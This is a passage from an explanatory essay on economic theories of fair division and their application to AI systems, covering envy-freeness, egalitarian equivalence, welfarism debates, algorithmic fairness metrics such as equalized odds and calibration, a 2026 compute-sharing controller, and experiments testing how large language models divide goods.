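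No single principle fits all the survey and laboratory evidence. People want everyone's basic needs met, want rewards to reflect the efforts and choices that people are responsible for, and dislike waste. How much each of these matters to them depends on the situation, including how they describe it and whom they compare. Someone may want equal shares of a windfall, unequal pay for unequal work, and extra help for a person who is ill, without being inconsistent.

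Evidence of this kind can count against a theory whose supporters say that it matches ordinary judgments. It also helps to predict when people will resist something they consider unfair. When Kahneman and colleagues described a drugstore that raised its prices because a competitor had temporarily closed, 68% of respondents said they would go to another drugstore five minutes further away. But the fact that most people think something unfair does not show that it is unfair without a further premise, for instance that the considered views of people with nothing at stake are a guide to what is right. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such a premise, and surveys cannot settle that disagreement.

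Kahneman and colleagues also asked 191 adults in Vancouver how a football team should distribute scarce tickets.

| Method | Ranked it most fair | Ranked it least fair |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 4% | 75% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Queue | 68% | 7% |

Economists would rank the three methods in the opposite order for efficiency, because an auction gives the tickets to those who will pay most and a queue wastes time. The team can predict from these answers that an auction would anger its supporters, but it would still have to decide whether avoiding that anger is worth the hours they would spend in line.

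## Why has no model become the standard?

A standard model of fairness would be a single rule that follows from axioms nearly everyone accepts and works for most of the problems people call questions of fairness. None of the models described so far fits this definition.

Nash's bargaining rule comes close to being a standard in form, because it is the only rule that satisfies his four axioms. But Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected one of the four, and the rule covers only how to share the gains from an agreement. No-envy applies to almost anything, including trades, losses and tax rebates, but many divisions usually satisfy it, and for Dora and Emil no efficient division does. Egalitarian equivalence gives them an answer, but somebody has to choose the reference bundle.

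The problems of fairness also vary widely. Zajac's *Political Economy of Fairness* (1996) surveys fairness theories for readers interested in policy, covering Rawls, Nozick, utilitarianism and superfairness, along with experiments on how people behave. Its case studies include progressive taxation, predatory pricing, mergers and safety regulation. A court could not use a test for sharing apples and bread to decide whether a firm's low prices are an unfair attack on its rivals. Ordinary opinion does not support a single rule either, because the weight people give to need, effort and waste depends on the situation.

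Several theorems show that fairness principles that look harmless separately can conflict. This suggests that the difficulty will last, although perhaps nobody has found the right axioms yet. The conflicts are worst when we try to rank divisions. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, note that economists long concentrated on finding the fairest division and knew little about how to rank the others. Governments need such rankings because they can rarely choose the fairest division and have to compare imperfect ones.

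### Moving goods from rich to poor

When money is the only good, egalitarians can rely on the Pigou-Dalton principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as the giver does not end up with less than the recipient. This principle is compatible with the principle that one division is better than another if everybody prefers it.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy cautiously extend the transfer principle to several goods. A transfer counts as an improvement only if the giver starts with at least as much of every good as the recipient and more of some, and still has at least as much of every good as the recipient afterward. They prove that even this cautious version conflicts with respect for unanimous preferences whenever two people have different tastes.

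For example, suppose Ann and Ben share 23 apples and 11 loaves in a year when apples are plentiful, and 16 apples and 25 loaves in a year when bread is plentiful. As before, Ann values only apples, and Ben values a loaf at two apples.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple year, before a transfer | 10 apples, 1 loaf | 13 apples, 10 loaves | 10 | 33 |
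| Apple year, after a transfer | 11 apples, 5 loaves | 12 apples, 6 loaves | 11 | 24 |
| Bread year, before a transfer | 12 apples, 14 loaves | 4 apples, 11 loaves | 12 | 26 |
| Bread year, after a transfer | 9 apples, 13 loaves | 7 apples, 12 loaves | 9 | 31 |

In the apple year Ben has more of both goods, so his transfer to Ann is an improvement. In the bread year Ann has more of both, so her transfer to Ben is also an improvement. But both of them prefer the first row to the fourth and the third row to the second. The second row is therefore at least as good as the first, the first is better than the fourth, the fourth is at least as good as the third, and the third is better than the second. These comparisons form a circle, so no consistent ranking can respect both principles.

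The circle arises because having more goods than someone else is different from being better off. Ann has more of everything than Ben in the fourth row and less of everything than he does in the first, but she prefers the first row because it gives her one more apple.

If only two people share a fixed stock, the conflict disappears. Ben could go from having more of everything than Ann to having less only by losing some of every good, and neither principle implies that he should. With three or more people, the conflict returns even if the stock is fixed, because the others can hold whatever Ann and Ben do not.

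Comparing bundles is still useful when we do not know people's preferences or should not use them. Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention black markets for kidneys, which show how much poor people would accept for one of theirs. They doubt that this information should count in deciding who should have what.

Another ranking does respect unanimous preferences. We fix the proportions of a reference stock, such as one apple per loaf. We score each division by the largest stock in those proportions that people could share efficiently, with nobody getting more of everything than anyone else and nobody better off than in the division we are scoring. But this ranking no longer treats every transfer from rich to poor as an improvement, and the scores depend on the proportions we chose.

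### Efficiency first or equity first

Another way to deal with conflicting principles is to give one priority. This does not help with transfers from rich to poor, since Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the circle remains whichever principle comes first. It is more promising for tests such as no-envy, which only sort divisions into fair and unfair.

Tadenuma (2002), in *Efficiency first or equity first?*, compares two ways to rank divisions. The efficiency-first ranking places one division above another if the first makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If neither division passes this test, the ranking places a fair division above an unfair one. The equity-first ranking applies the same two tests in the opposite order.

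These rankings can disagree about simple cases. In Tadenuma (2002), *Egalitarian-Equivalence and the Pareto Principle for Social Preferences*, two people share a taste for mixtures, and each values a unit of the good they have less of at 3 and a unit of the other good at 1. If one has 8 apples and 2 loaves and the other has 2 apples and 8 loaves, each has a utility of 14. If one instead has 6 of each good and the other has 4 of each, their utilities are 24 and 16. Both prefer the second division, so the efficiency-first ranking places it higher. But only the first division is egalitarian-equivalent, so the equity-first ranking reverses the order.

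Tadenuma also proves that the efficiency-first ranking can contain cycles, in which a chain of comparisons from better to worse leads back to where it started. An example with Ann, Ben and Cal shows this, using no-envy as the test of fairness.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cal | Utilities | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 apples, 5 loaves | 16 loaves | 13 apples, 6 loaves | 14, 32, 19 | None |
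| Q | 14 apples | 21 loaves | 13 apples, 6 loaves | 14, 42, 19 | Cal envies Ben |
| R | 10 apples, 5 loaves | 7 apples, 12 loaves | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 10, 31, 20 | None |
| S | 10 apples | 7 apples, 17 loaves | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 10, 41, 20 | Cal envies Ben |

Q ranks above P because Ann has given Ben five loaves that she has no use for, and nobody is worse off. R ranks above Q because some people prefer R and others prefer Q, but only R is free of envy. S ranks above R because Ann has again given Ben her loaves. But P ranks above S for the same reason R ranks above Q, so a group that followed this ranking could keep replacing one division with a higher-ranked one and end up where it started.

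The equity-first ranking can avoid circles, but very small changes to a division can change which division it ranks higher. Suppose three people have the same tastes. One division gives each of them one apple and one loaf, and another gives them 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 of each. The equity-first ranking places the first division higher, although everyone would have more than twice as much in the second. If the second division instead gives everyone exactly two of each, the order reverses. Tadenuma proves that no equity-first ranking based on egalitarian equivalence can avoid such jumps.

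Egalitarian equivalence also has a consistent efficiency-first ranking, which Pazner and Schmeidler proposed in 1978. We fix the proportions of the reference bundle and measure each person's position by the size of the reference bundle they find as good as their own. We then rank divisions by the position of the worst-off person. Tadenuma proves that, for any fixed proportions, this is the only consistent ranking without jumps that always follows unanimous preferences and otherwise puts egalitarian-equivalent divisions above the rest.

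A theorem of this kind could produce a standard model, but the axioms here do not determine the proportions, which greatly affect what Ann gets. Tadenuma leaves it to future research to find an ethical principle that justifies one choice of proportions.

### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think we should judge laws and policies only by how they affect people's well-being, and give fairness no weight of its own. Economists call a method of judging policies "welfarist" if it depends only on people's utilities. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) that any other method must sometimes favour an option that makes everybody worse off.

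Kaplow and Shavell's *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000) also gives a simpler argument about people in identical situations. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident and to suffer one. Under one rule, careless drivers compensate their victims through the courts. Under another, everyone claims from their own insurer. The second rule costs each driver $20 a year less and makes no other difference to anyone. Choosing the first rule because wrongdoers ought to compensate their victims therefore makes every driver $20 a year worse off.

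The more general proof does not assume that people are identical. It starts with two systems, and each person is as well off under one as under the other. In the first, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In the second, they pay equally costly fines, and social insurance covers the victims' losses. Anyone who gives independent weight to compensation by the wrongdoer must prefer the first system in some such case. Suppose the second system saves each person a penny in administrative costs. If compensation by the wrongdoer matters at all, it should matter more than a penny, so that person must still prefer the first system even though everyone is better off under the second.

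Kaplow and Shavell object to principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime" and "rewards should depend on merit", but not to principles about the distribution of well-being itself, which may be utilitarian or egalitarian. But their argument counts against ranking divisions by no-envy. Fay and Gus, for example, both prefer the mismatched division, where they envy each other, to the envy-free lopsided one.

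The law professor Howard Chang accepted the proof but rejected two of its assumptions. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he suggests that everyone has a right to the fairest option but may waive it. If everyone prefers another option, they all waive their rights and that option is chosen. If even one person objects, the fairest option is chosen. This rule gives weight to fairness and never makes everyone worse off.

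The first assumption Chang's rule violates is continuity, which in the proof means that a large unfairness must outweigh a small enough saving. Kaplow and Shavell object that under his rule a billionth of a cent could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone gains, and that fairness otherwise outweighs any amount of welfare. Somebody loses in nearly every real decision, so his rule usually gives fairness a great deal of weight.

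The other assumption is independence, which requires that our ranking of two options not depend on whether a third is available. Chang defends violating it with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A prudish man would rather nobody read a certain book, but he would rather read it himself than let a certain woman read it. She would like to read it, but would like it even more if he had to. If she cannot read it, he can insist that nobody does. If she can, and has a right to, both prefer that he read it rather than her.

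Kaplow and Shavell find it absurd that an option nobody will choose should affect which of two others is morally better. In their example, everyone but one very rich man is close to starvation. A reform would help them all greatly but would cost him a cent and violate one of his rights in a trivial way. They claim that Chang's approach would let him veto it, unless another option were available that was worse for everyone than the reform but violated nobody's rights. Chang replies that a reasonable theory of fairness would never have given the rich man that veto, because it would have counted the others' hunger from the start. His reply deals with the example, but the ranking of two options can still depend on a third, because his approach lets people waive their rights.

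In a comment on the 2001 article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) pointed out that the proof concerns one society with one set of tastes, whereas many economists also require a welfarist method to treat utilities in the same way in every society. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant because the principles they criticize apply within a single society.

Once we know people's tastes, the ranking that Pazner and Schmeidler proposed depends only on their utilities, because the size of the reference bundle is itself a utility number. The ranking therefore respects unanimous preferences, but it still expresses an idea of fairness, since the reference bundle determines how we compare Ann's position with Ben's. The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants merit or proper punishment to count separately from welfare, but it does not rule out every theory of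 fair division.

One can also accept the proof and give up the Pareto principle instead. Someone who thinks justice requires wrongdoers to compensate their victims may accept everyone losing a penny for it. Kaplow and Shavell would reply that such principles seem to come from concern for people who might be treated unfairly, and that those people would lose too.

If we accept Kaplow and Shavell's position, well-being becomes the standard, and fairness matters only indirectly. People may be upset by unfair treatment, a fair rule may be a good guide to what improves welfare, and teaching children to be fair makes them less likely to take advantage of others. But this position still gives no reason to prefer maximin over the greatest sum of utilities, or the reverse, because both rules depend only on utilities.

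### How far general theories reach

Some economists have tried to include several ideas of fairness in one theory. *Compensation and responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) describes an early attempt by Serge Kolm, who proposed a range of tests in 1972. They range from no-envy over resources, which leaves people to bear the consequences of their personal characteristics, to equal utility, which compensates them for all of those characteristics. Under a test in between, we might compensate Emil for baking slowly but not for valuing his rest.

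Fleurbaey and Maniquet separate two questions that such theories have to answer. The first is which disadvantages call for compensation, and the second is how to reward the things that people are responsible for. In their main example, a person's welfare is

u = (x + y) · z,

where *x* is the resources they receive from the government, *y* is their social background and *z* is their effort. Background and effort are each either 1 or 3, a quarter of the population has each combination, and the government has an average of four units per person to distribute. The table compares two policies.

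| Background | Effort | Policy A: resources | Policy A: welfare | Policy B: resources | Policy B: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | High | 5 | 18 | 8 | 27 |
| Rich | Low | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rich | High | 3 | 18 | 6 | 27 |

Compensation alone is not enough to choose between the two policies. Both fully compensate for background, because people who make the same effort reach the same welfare. Policy A gives people with the same background the same resources, whatever their effort. Fleurbaey and Maniquet call this neutral treatment of effort "natural reward". Policy B gives more to those who work hard, because they get more welfare from the same resources, and it achieves the greatest total welfare that full compensation allows.

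Compensation and natural reward can also conflict. Suppose that welfare is instead *x* · *z* + *y*. Among people who make little effort, the poor need two more units of resources than the rich to reach the same welfare. Among people who make a great effort, each unit adds three times as much welfare, so the poor need only two thirds of a unit more. But if effort does not affect what people receive, the difference in resources between poor and rich has to be the same in both groups.

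Fleurbaey and Maniquet point out that if compensation took priority, poor people who make little effort would get a larger transfer partly because their lack of effort makes each unit less useful to them. Their theory lets us state both principles in one model and prove when they conflict, but it does not determine which should take priority.

### Where the models disagree

Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, separates ethical from technical versions of welfarism. It helps to divide disagreements about fairness in a similar way, because most have a part that evidence or proof can settle and a part that depends on values.

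| Question | Example | What facts or proof can settle | What remains ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should we compare? | Pia does not want Otto's trade but does want his bundle | Who envies which bundles, trades or losses | Which of these comparisons matters |
| What information may we use? | Maximin compares Ann's satisfaction with Ben's, but no-envy does not | How well we can measure satisfaction, and why Ann does not eat bread | Which differences between people deserve compensation |
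| What baseline counts? | The Nash rule gives Ann 18 apples if the alternative is nothing, and 13.5 if it is the equal split | Who made, bought or stole what, and what would happen without an agreement | Whether any of this should affect people's shares |
| Which axiom should give way? | Dora and Emil cannot have both efficiency and no-envy | Which axioms conflict, and how often the conflict arises in practice | Which one to give up |

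Better measurement would not settle every disagreement about fairness. Suppose we could measure satisfaction perfectly and found that someone needed rare and costly food to be as happy as everyone else. Maximin would give that person more than others. Many philosophers would object that people are responsible for their own tastes, and measuring satisfaction could not show whether the objection is right.

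But the facts of a particular case can make an ethical disagreement unimportant. If everyone has the same tastes, for instance, we can help the poor as Fleurbaey and Trannoy describe without going against what everyone prefers. And when Jana much prefers wheat and Karl much prefers beans, each ends up with the same bundle after trade under all three rules, so they need not agree on how much Jana's larger deposit should count.

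## What must be decided before an AI can be programmed to be fair?

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal pool their food and tell an AI system to divide it fairly. This instruction is too vague to program until the designer decides who counts, what to divide, how to learn people's tastes, who owned what beforehand, which test of fairness to use, and what to do when the test conflicts with efficiency. If the designer overlooks one of these questions, the way the program works will still settle it.

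The table starts from the equal-income market, where Ann gets 18 apples, and changes one answer at a time.

| Choice | Answer that gives Ann 18 apples | Another answer | What Ann gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The three people present | Ann's absent twin, who has the same tastes, counts too | 13.5 apples |
| What to divide | All the food together | Apples and bread separately | 9 apples |
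| How to learn tastes | Ask each person | Assume that everyone has average tastes | 9 apples, 9 loaves |
| Baseline | Everyone has an equal claim to everything | Ben baked the bread and owns it | 9 apples |
| Test | Equal-income market | Egalitarian equivalence, with a reference bundle in proportion to the stock | 12 apples |
| Role of efficiency | Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses | The greatest total utility that no-envy allows | 13.5 apples |

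In the second row, each person gets a third of the apples, and Ben and Cal split the bread because Ann has no use for it. She loses the nine apples she could have earned by selling her share of the loaves. In the fourth row, everyone again gets nine apples. Ben would want at least two apples for a loaf and Cal would give only one, so nobody trades.

### Does "fair" already have a definite meaning?

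The designer might hope that the word "fair" settles these questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the word names something definite. In his dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), three people find a pie in a forest. Yancy wants to cut it into three equal parts, Zaire wants half because he is hungry, and Xannon wants to average everyone's idea of a fair division.

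In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky argues that we judge the world by comparing it with a logical standard that is not a thing in the world, just as we can do arithmetic with heaps of apples without finding a number among them. On this view, equal thirds are fair even if Zaire uses the word "fair" for something else.

Many readers disagreed. One asked whether equal thirds would still be fair if all three people were poisoned and the only antidote was a whole pie. Another suggested that Zaire might claim a share for his dog, and a third thought the pie probably belonged to whoever had baked it. In *Giving N people each 1/Nth is nonetheless a fair sort of thing*, a commenter proposes dividing the pie by body weight or metabolic rate, since the number of people is not the best predictor of how useful food will be.

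Yudkowsky's view can still hold in these cases if "fair" refers to a procedure that considers need and ownership and gives equal thirds only when the people don't differ in either. But a designer would then need the whole procedure, which the easy case of the pie does not provide. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem in the comments, where he asks how political philosophy would tell us to build a superintelligence that can answer moral questions only if we specify them precisely.

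The dispute affects what a system should do when people disagree. If Yudkowsky is right, Zaire may be mistaken, and the system could try to work out the correct answer. If there is no single concept of fairness, the system can only explain what each person means and help them agree on a rule.

### Whose goals count?

Yudkowsky says he wrote the dialogue partly for people who ask whom a "friendly" AI would be friendly to. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, answer by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people, and "social alignment" if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

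In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarized, and he leaves it running. The system has direct alignment but not social alignment. Similarly, a directly aligned system for dividing the food might give Ann all 27 apples if she operates it.

Social alignment is harder to define because the system needs some way to combine everyone's interests. Economists use a social welfare function, a formula that turns people's utilities into a single score. The greatest sum and maximin are two such formulas, and they divide the food very differently. Korinek and Balwit think ideal social alignment is unattainable in practice and that designers will have to work with a partial ranking of outcomes. Such a ranking could rule out giving Ann bread that she would waste, but it might not determine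 how many apples she should get in return.

Korinek and Balwit also expect that social alignment will usually require outside intervention through laws, norms or markets, since an operator may gain from harming others. In *Scalable Fairness*, Malgieri (2025) argues that legal duties of fairness should grow with the power one party has over the other. By that standard, a company whose system feeds a whole town would owe its users more than Ann would owe Ben and Cal.

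### When people misreport what they want

Even if everyone agrees on a rule, a system that asks people about their tastes gives them a reason to lie. Xannon's rule, which averages everyone's proposals, has this kind of weakness. If Xannon and Yancy each propose equal thirds and Zaire claims the whole pie, Zaire gets five ninths.

More careful rules have similar problems. Suppose the system uses egalitarian equivalence with a reference bundle proportional to the stock, so everyone gets the same fraction of what they say the whole stock is worth to them. If Ann admits she has no use for bread, she gets 12 apples. Suppose she instead says a loaf is worth 0.9 apples to her.

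| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann is honest | 12 apples | 18 loaves | 15 apples, 9 loaves |
| If Ann lies | 19 apples | 15 loaves | 8 apples, 12 loaves |
| True utility if Ann is honest | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| True utility if Ann lies | 19 | 30 | 20 |

Ann now claims to value the whole stock at 27 + 0.9 × 27 = 51.3 apples, so her 19 apples appear to be only 37% of it. Ben and Cal also each get 37% of what the stock is worth to them, so the system records a perfectly fair division, even though Ann actually has 70% of what she wanted.

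The lie works only because Ann still claims to slightly prefer apples. If she said a loaf was worth 1.1 apples, the system would give her about 7.3 apples and 12.2 loaves, which is worse for her than telling the truth. To lie successfully, she needs to know something about the others' tastes.

The same lie would not help her in the equal-income market, where she would get 18 apples either way. None of the three can gain there by misstating what a loaf is worth, but in other cases lying can help. Suppose Ben and Cal alone share 18 apples and 18 loaves. If both are honest, the market gives Ben the loaves and Cal the apples. If Cal claims that a loaf is worth 1.8 apples to him, the price rises to 1.8, and he gets all the apples and four loaves, leaving Ben with 14 loaves. Such lies cannot change an equal split, but only because it ignores what people want.

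The system could watch what people do instead of asking them. *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a 2025 workshop draft by the philosopher Ruth Chang, discusses Stuart Russell's version of this idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and becomes less so by interacting with them. Chang objects that at some point it will treat its learning as complete, whether or not it has learned the right thing. People can also mislead a system that watches them, as Ann could by eating bread for a week before the division.

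### Four designs

Once the system has some information about tastes, it can use that information in at least four ways. It can follow a fixed rule, maximize a weighted mixture of goals, pursue one goal subject to a fairness constraint, or show people the conflict and ask them to choose. The table gives results for the first three. In the weighted objective, *w* is the weight on total utility, and the remaining weight goes to the lowest utility.

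| Design | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: equal-income market | 18 apples | 18 loaves | 9 apples, 9 loaves |
| Weighted objective, *w* = 0.34 | 13.5 apples | 27 loaves | 13.5 apples |
| Weighted objective, *w* = 0.33 | 21.6 apples | 10.8 loaves | 5.4 apples, 16.2 loaves |
| Constraint: greatest total utility without envy | 13.5 apples | 20.25 loaves | 13.5 apples, 6.75 loaves |

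A fixed rule is predictable and easy to check, but it ignores any fact that its designer left out, such as why Ann avoids bread. A rule can also use a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Ruth Chang gives the example of Amazon's recruitment software, which was meant to find the best candidates but favoured people who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so the software marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs.

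Some rules are also hard to compute. Endriss shows in a 2024 lecture that when goods are indivisible, finding the maximin allocation is NP-hard, even for two people with additive utilities. This means no known method solves every large case quickly, so a designer may have to accept an approximation.

A weighted objective can balance several goals, but the effect of a given weight may be hard to foresee. Each loaf that moves from Ben to Cal lowers total utility by one. If Cal gives Ann half an apple in return, the lowest utility rises by a half. The exchange raises the weighted objective if (1 − *w*)/2 is greater than *w*, that is, if *w* is below one third. Lowering the weight from 0.34 to 0.33 therefore takes 16.2 loaves from Ben.

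If fairness is a constraint, the system never trades it away, but may provide no more of it than the constraint requires. In the example, Ann gets 13.5 apples, the fewest she can get in any efficient envy-free division. Sometimes the only way to meet the constraint is to do something absurd, such as leaving a house empty because two people want it and cannot use money or a lottery to settle who gets it.

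If the system instead asks people to choose, it exposes the conflict but may not resolve it. Suppose it offers Ann, Ben and Cal the equal-income market, egalitarian equivalence and maximin. Ann does best under maximin and Cal under egalitarian equivalence, while Ben likes the equal-income market and egalitarian equivalence equally. Somebody still has to decide which options to show and whose answer counts. Asking is also impractical when a system makes thousands of decisions an hour.

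Ruth Chang nevertheless thinks that people should make the hard choices. In her earlier work, she argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose we cannot say whether the market or egalitarian equivalence is fairer to the three. If they were equally fair, even a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. If we still cannot choose after the improvement, they were not equally fair.

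A system that gives every option a single score cannot represent two options as neither equal nor one better than the other, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang therefore wants machines to process information about values directly, and to turn to people when a choice is hard in this way. But the machine would first have to recognize such a choice. Someone who thinks there is always a best answer would say that we are just uncertain what it is, and would want the machine to gather more evidence before asking anyone to decide.

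### Preferring steps that the system can undo

A designer who is unsure about these choices might tell the system to prefer reversible actions, meaning ones it can later undo. This would mainly protect people from the system's mistakes. Suppose it hands out the food over three days and wrongly assumes at first that everyone has average tastes. On the first day it gives each person three apples and three loaves. When Ann leaves her bread, the system can correct its estimate and still bring her up to 18 apples by the third day. If it had handed out everything at once, Ben and Cal might have eaten their apples before anyone noticed the error.

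The preference gives much less help in choosing a division. Until somebody eats, the system can take back 18 apples from Ann as easily as 12, so reversibility does not favor either division. The preference may also favor whoever already has the goods. If Ben holds all the food, the system can leave it with him today and still redistribute it tomorrow, but it cannot recover food once Ann has eaten it, so a system that always chose the more reversible step might never give her anything.

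A decision may be reversible for one person but not for another. A bank that refuses a loan today can approve it next month, but the applicant may have lost the house by then, so refusing is not necessarily the cautious choice.

### When the system predicts instead of dividing

Loans also raise a different problem, because the bank has to predict who will repay. Computer scientists often test such predictions by comparing groups defined by traits such as sex or race. One test, demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group get a loan. Another, equalized odds, requires that the bank mistakenly refuse the same share of those who would repay in each group, and mistakenly lend to the same share of those who would not.

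A third requirement, calibration, is that predicted chances match actual rates, so that 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that such criteria are generally incompatible. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij 2026) states the result for a lender that approves everyone above a fixed chance of repayment. If the lender's predictions are calibrated, it can satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have the same average rate of repayment (the base rate) or if it can predict with certainty who will repay.

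In de Raaij's example, the bank lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. The chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in the first group, and from 50% to 100% in the second. The table shows what happens if each group has 960 applicants.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 | 720 |
| Get a loan | 240 | 480 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 210 | 420 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 270 | 300 |
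| Share of borrowers who repay | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Share of applicants who get a loan | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those who would repay but get no loan | 56% | 42% |

The bank treats people with the same chance of repaying alike, but it fails demographic parity and equalized odds. It could refuse 42% of good borrowers in each group by lowering the first group's threshold to about 65%. It would then lend to someone from the first group with a 70% chance of repaying, but refuse someone from the second group with the same chance. Even then, the bank would make the other kind of error at different rates, lending to about 13% of those in the first group who would not repay and 25% of those in the second.

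No-envy does not help either. As de Raaij points out, everybody wants a loan, so no-envy requires that all applicants have the same chance of getting one. The test is more useful for online advertisements, because people want to see different ones.

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9% of African Americans and 23.5% of white people as higher risk. De Raaij presents this as evidence of bias, but adds that the picture is more complicated. When groups reoffend at different rates, even an accurate program that applies one threshold to everyone will usually produce unequal error rates, so the gap alone does not show what went wrong.

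Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that regulators should let an algorithm predict as accurately as it can, instead of putting fairness constraints on its predictions, and then set different thresholds for different groups according to the weight society gives each group's welfare. He cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, this approach can reproduce the results of any algorithm that satisfies typical fairness constraints, and may do better. He also warns that forcing error rates to be equal can leave both groups worse off than they need to be.

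Gans's approach makes the value judgement easier to see, but somebody still has to choose the weights. It may also treat two applicants with the same chance of repaying differently because they belong to different groups. Gans regards this as a legitimate part of policy, while someone who cares mainly about individuals may regard it as the unfairness to avoid.

The debate remained open in 2026. According to de Raaij, researchers have proposed dozens of fairness axioms over the past decade without agreeing on one, which confuses practitioners and slows the use of fairness-aware systems. De Raaij contrasts this with broad agreement that no-envy captures a compelling ideal in fair division. This seems to overstate that agreement slightly, because although economists agree on what no-envy means, some prefer egalitarian equivalence or reject both.

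### A 2026 proposal for computable fairness

Some researchers hope to avoid these disputes by treating fairness as an engineering problem. In *Computable Fairness*, Park and Kim (2026) propose a way to share scarce computing time among many users or AI agents. They ask which rule a system can compute and run reliably, and leave aside which allocation is philosophically just.

Each user *i* has a contribution score zᵢ, and receives the share

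Pᵢ = e^(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βzⱼ).

The number β controls how strongly the shares favor high scores. Suppose three users have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| β | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The operator chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1. The system then looks for the β that minimizes

λ · (efficiency loss) + (1 − λ) · (fairness loss).

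The efficiency loss is smaller when more of the resource goes to users with high scores. The fairness loss is smaller when the shares are more even, as measured by entropy. Park and Kim also cap the share that any user can have. While the system runs, it compares the largest recent share *y* with a target ρ and adjusts β:

new β = old β − η(*y* − ρ).

In the simulations, η is 6, so if one user has 45% and the target is 40%, β falls by 0.3 before any smoothing. The next round of shares is then more even.

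Park and Kim simulated 1,000 users, with a surge in demand, a loss of capacity, and a period when the top user's score was artificially high. They compared their controller with a rule that always served the user with the highest score.

| | Highest score first | Park and Kim's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed per step | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Peak share of the largest user | 47% | 36% |
| Time above the target share | 10.9% | 1.3% |
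| Average delay, in steps | 41 | 66 |

The controller therefore prevented one user from dominating with almost no loss of completed jobs, though the average delay rose by about 60%. It also limited how much a user could gain from an inflated score. Park and Kim acknowledge that the simulations are simplified. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their controller with established fair methods, such as max-min fairness, which resembles the maximin rule, so the results do not show whether it limits concentration better than those methods.

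Park and Kim also claim that fairness becomes part of the system instead of a norm imposed from outside. This seems overstated, because the operator still chooses the weight, the target share and what counts as a contribution. The formula also doesn't account for what people want. If Ann, Ben and Cal had equal scores and the system applied the formula to each good, they would get the wasteful equal split.

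The formula does not settle who counts either. If two users have equal scores, each gets half. If one of them opens a second account with the same score, that user gets two thirds in total. The cap does not prevent this, because it applies to each account separately. A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue raised the same problem in 2008, asking why Zaire doesn't divide himself in two, collect a share for each half and merge back together.

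## Which idea of fairness do current AI systems follow?

All the designs discussed so far need someone to write down a rule. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will divide goods or money without one, using patterns it picked up in training. Researchers find out which tests of fairness its answers pass by giving it things to divide, as economists do with students in a laboratory. The results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

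### Proposing a division

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. In each problem, a few people share some indivisible items, and the question lists how many points each item is worth to each person. Three of the problems also include money. Hosseini and Khanna asked the models for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

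In one problem, three people share three items and five units of money, and each unit is worth one point to anyone. The first person values the items at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. Suppose the first person gets the first item, the second person the second and the third person the third. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has a utility of 45, but the third person envies the first because the third values the first item at 50. If the third person gets the money instead, nobody envies anybody, but the utilities are unequal, at 45, 40 and 50.

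| Division | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilities | 55% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| No envy, and efficient | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Greatest total | 5% | 16% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Other efficient divisions | 15% | 60% | 59% | 79% | 26% |
| Anything else | 12% | 16% | 35% | 13% | 54% |

More than half the people used the money to make everyone equally well off, but the models rarely did. Most answers from three of the models were efficient but failed both tests of fairness. For example, splitting the money three ways is efficient, but utilities remain unequal and the third person still envies the first.

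The next table shows how often the answers passed each test across all ten problems. An answer can pass more than one test. Hosseini and Khanna call a division equitable if it makes the gap between the highest and lowest utility as small as possible.

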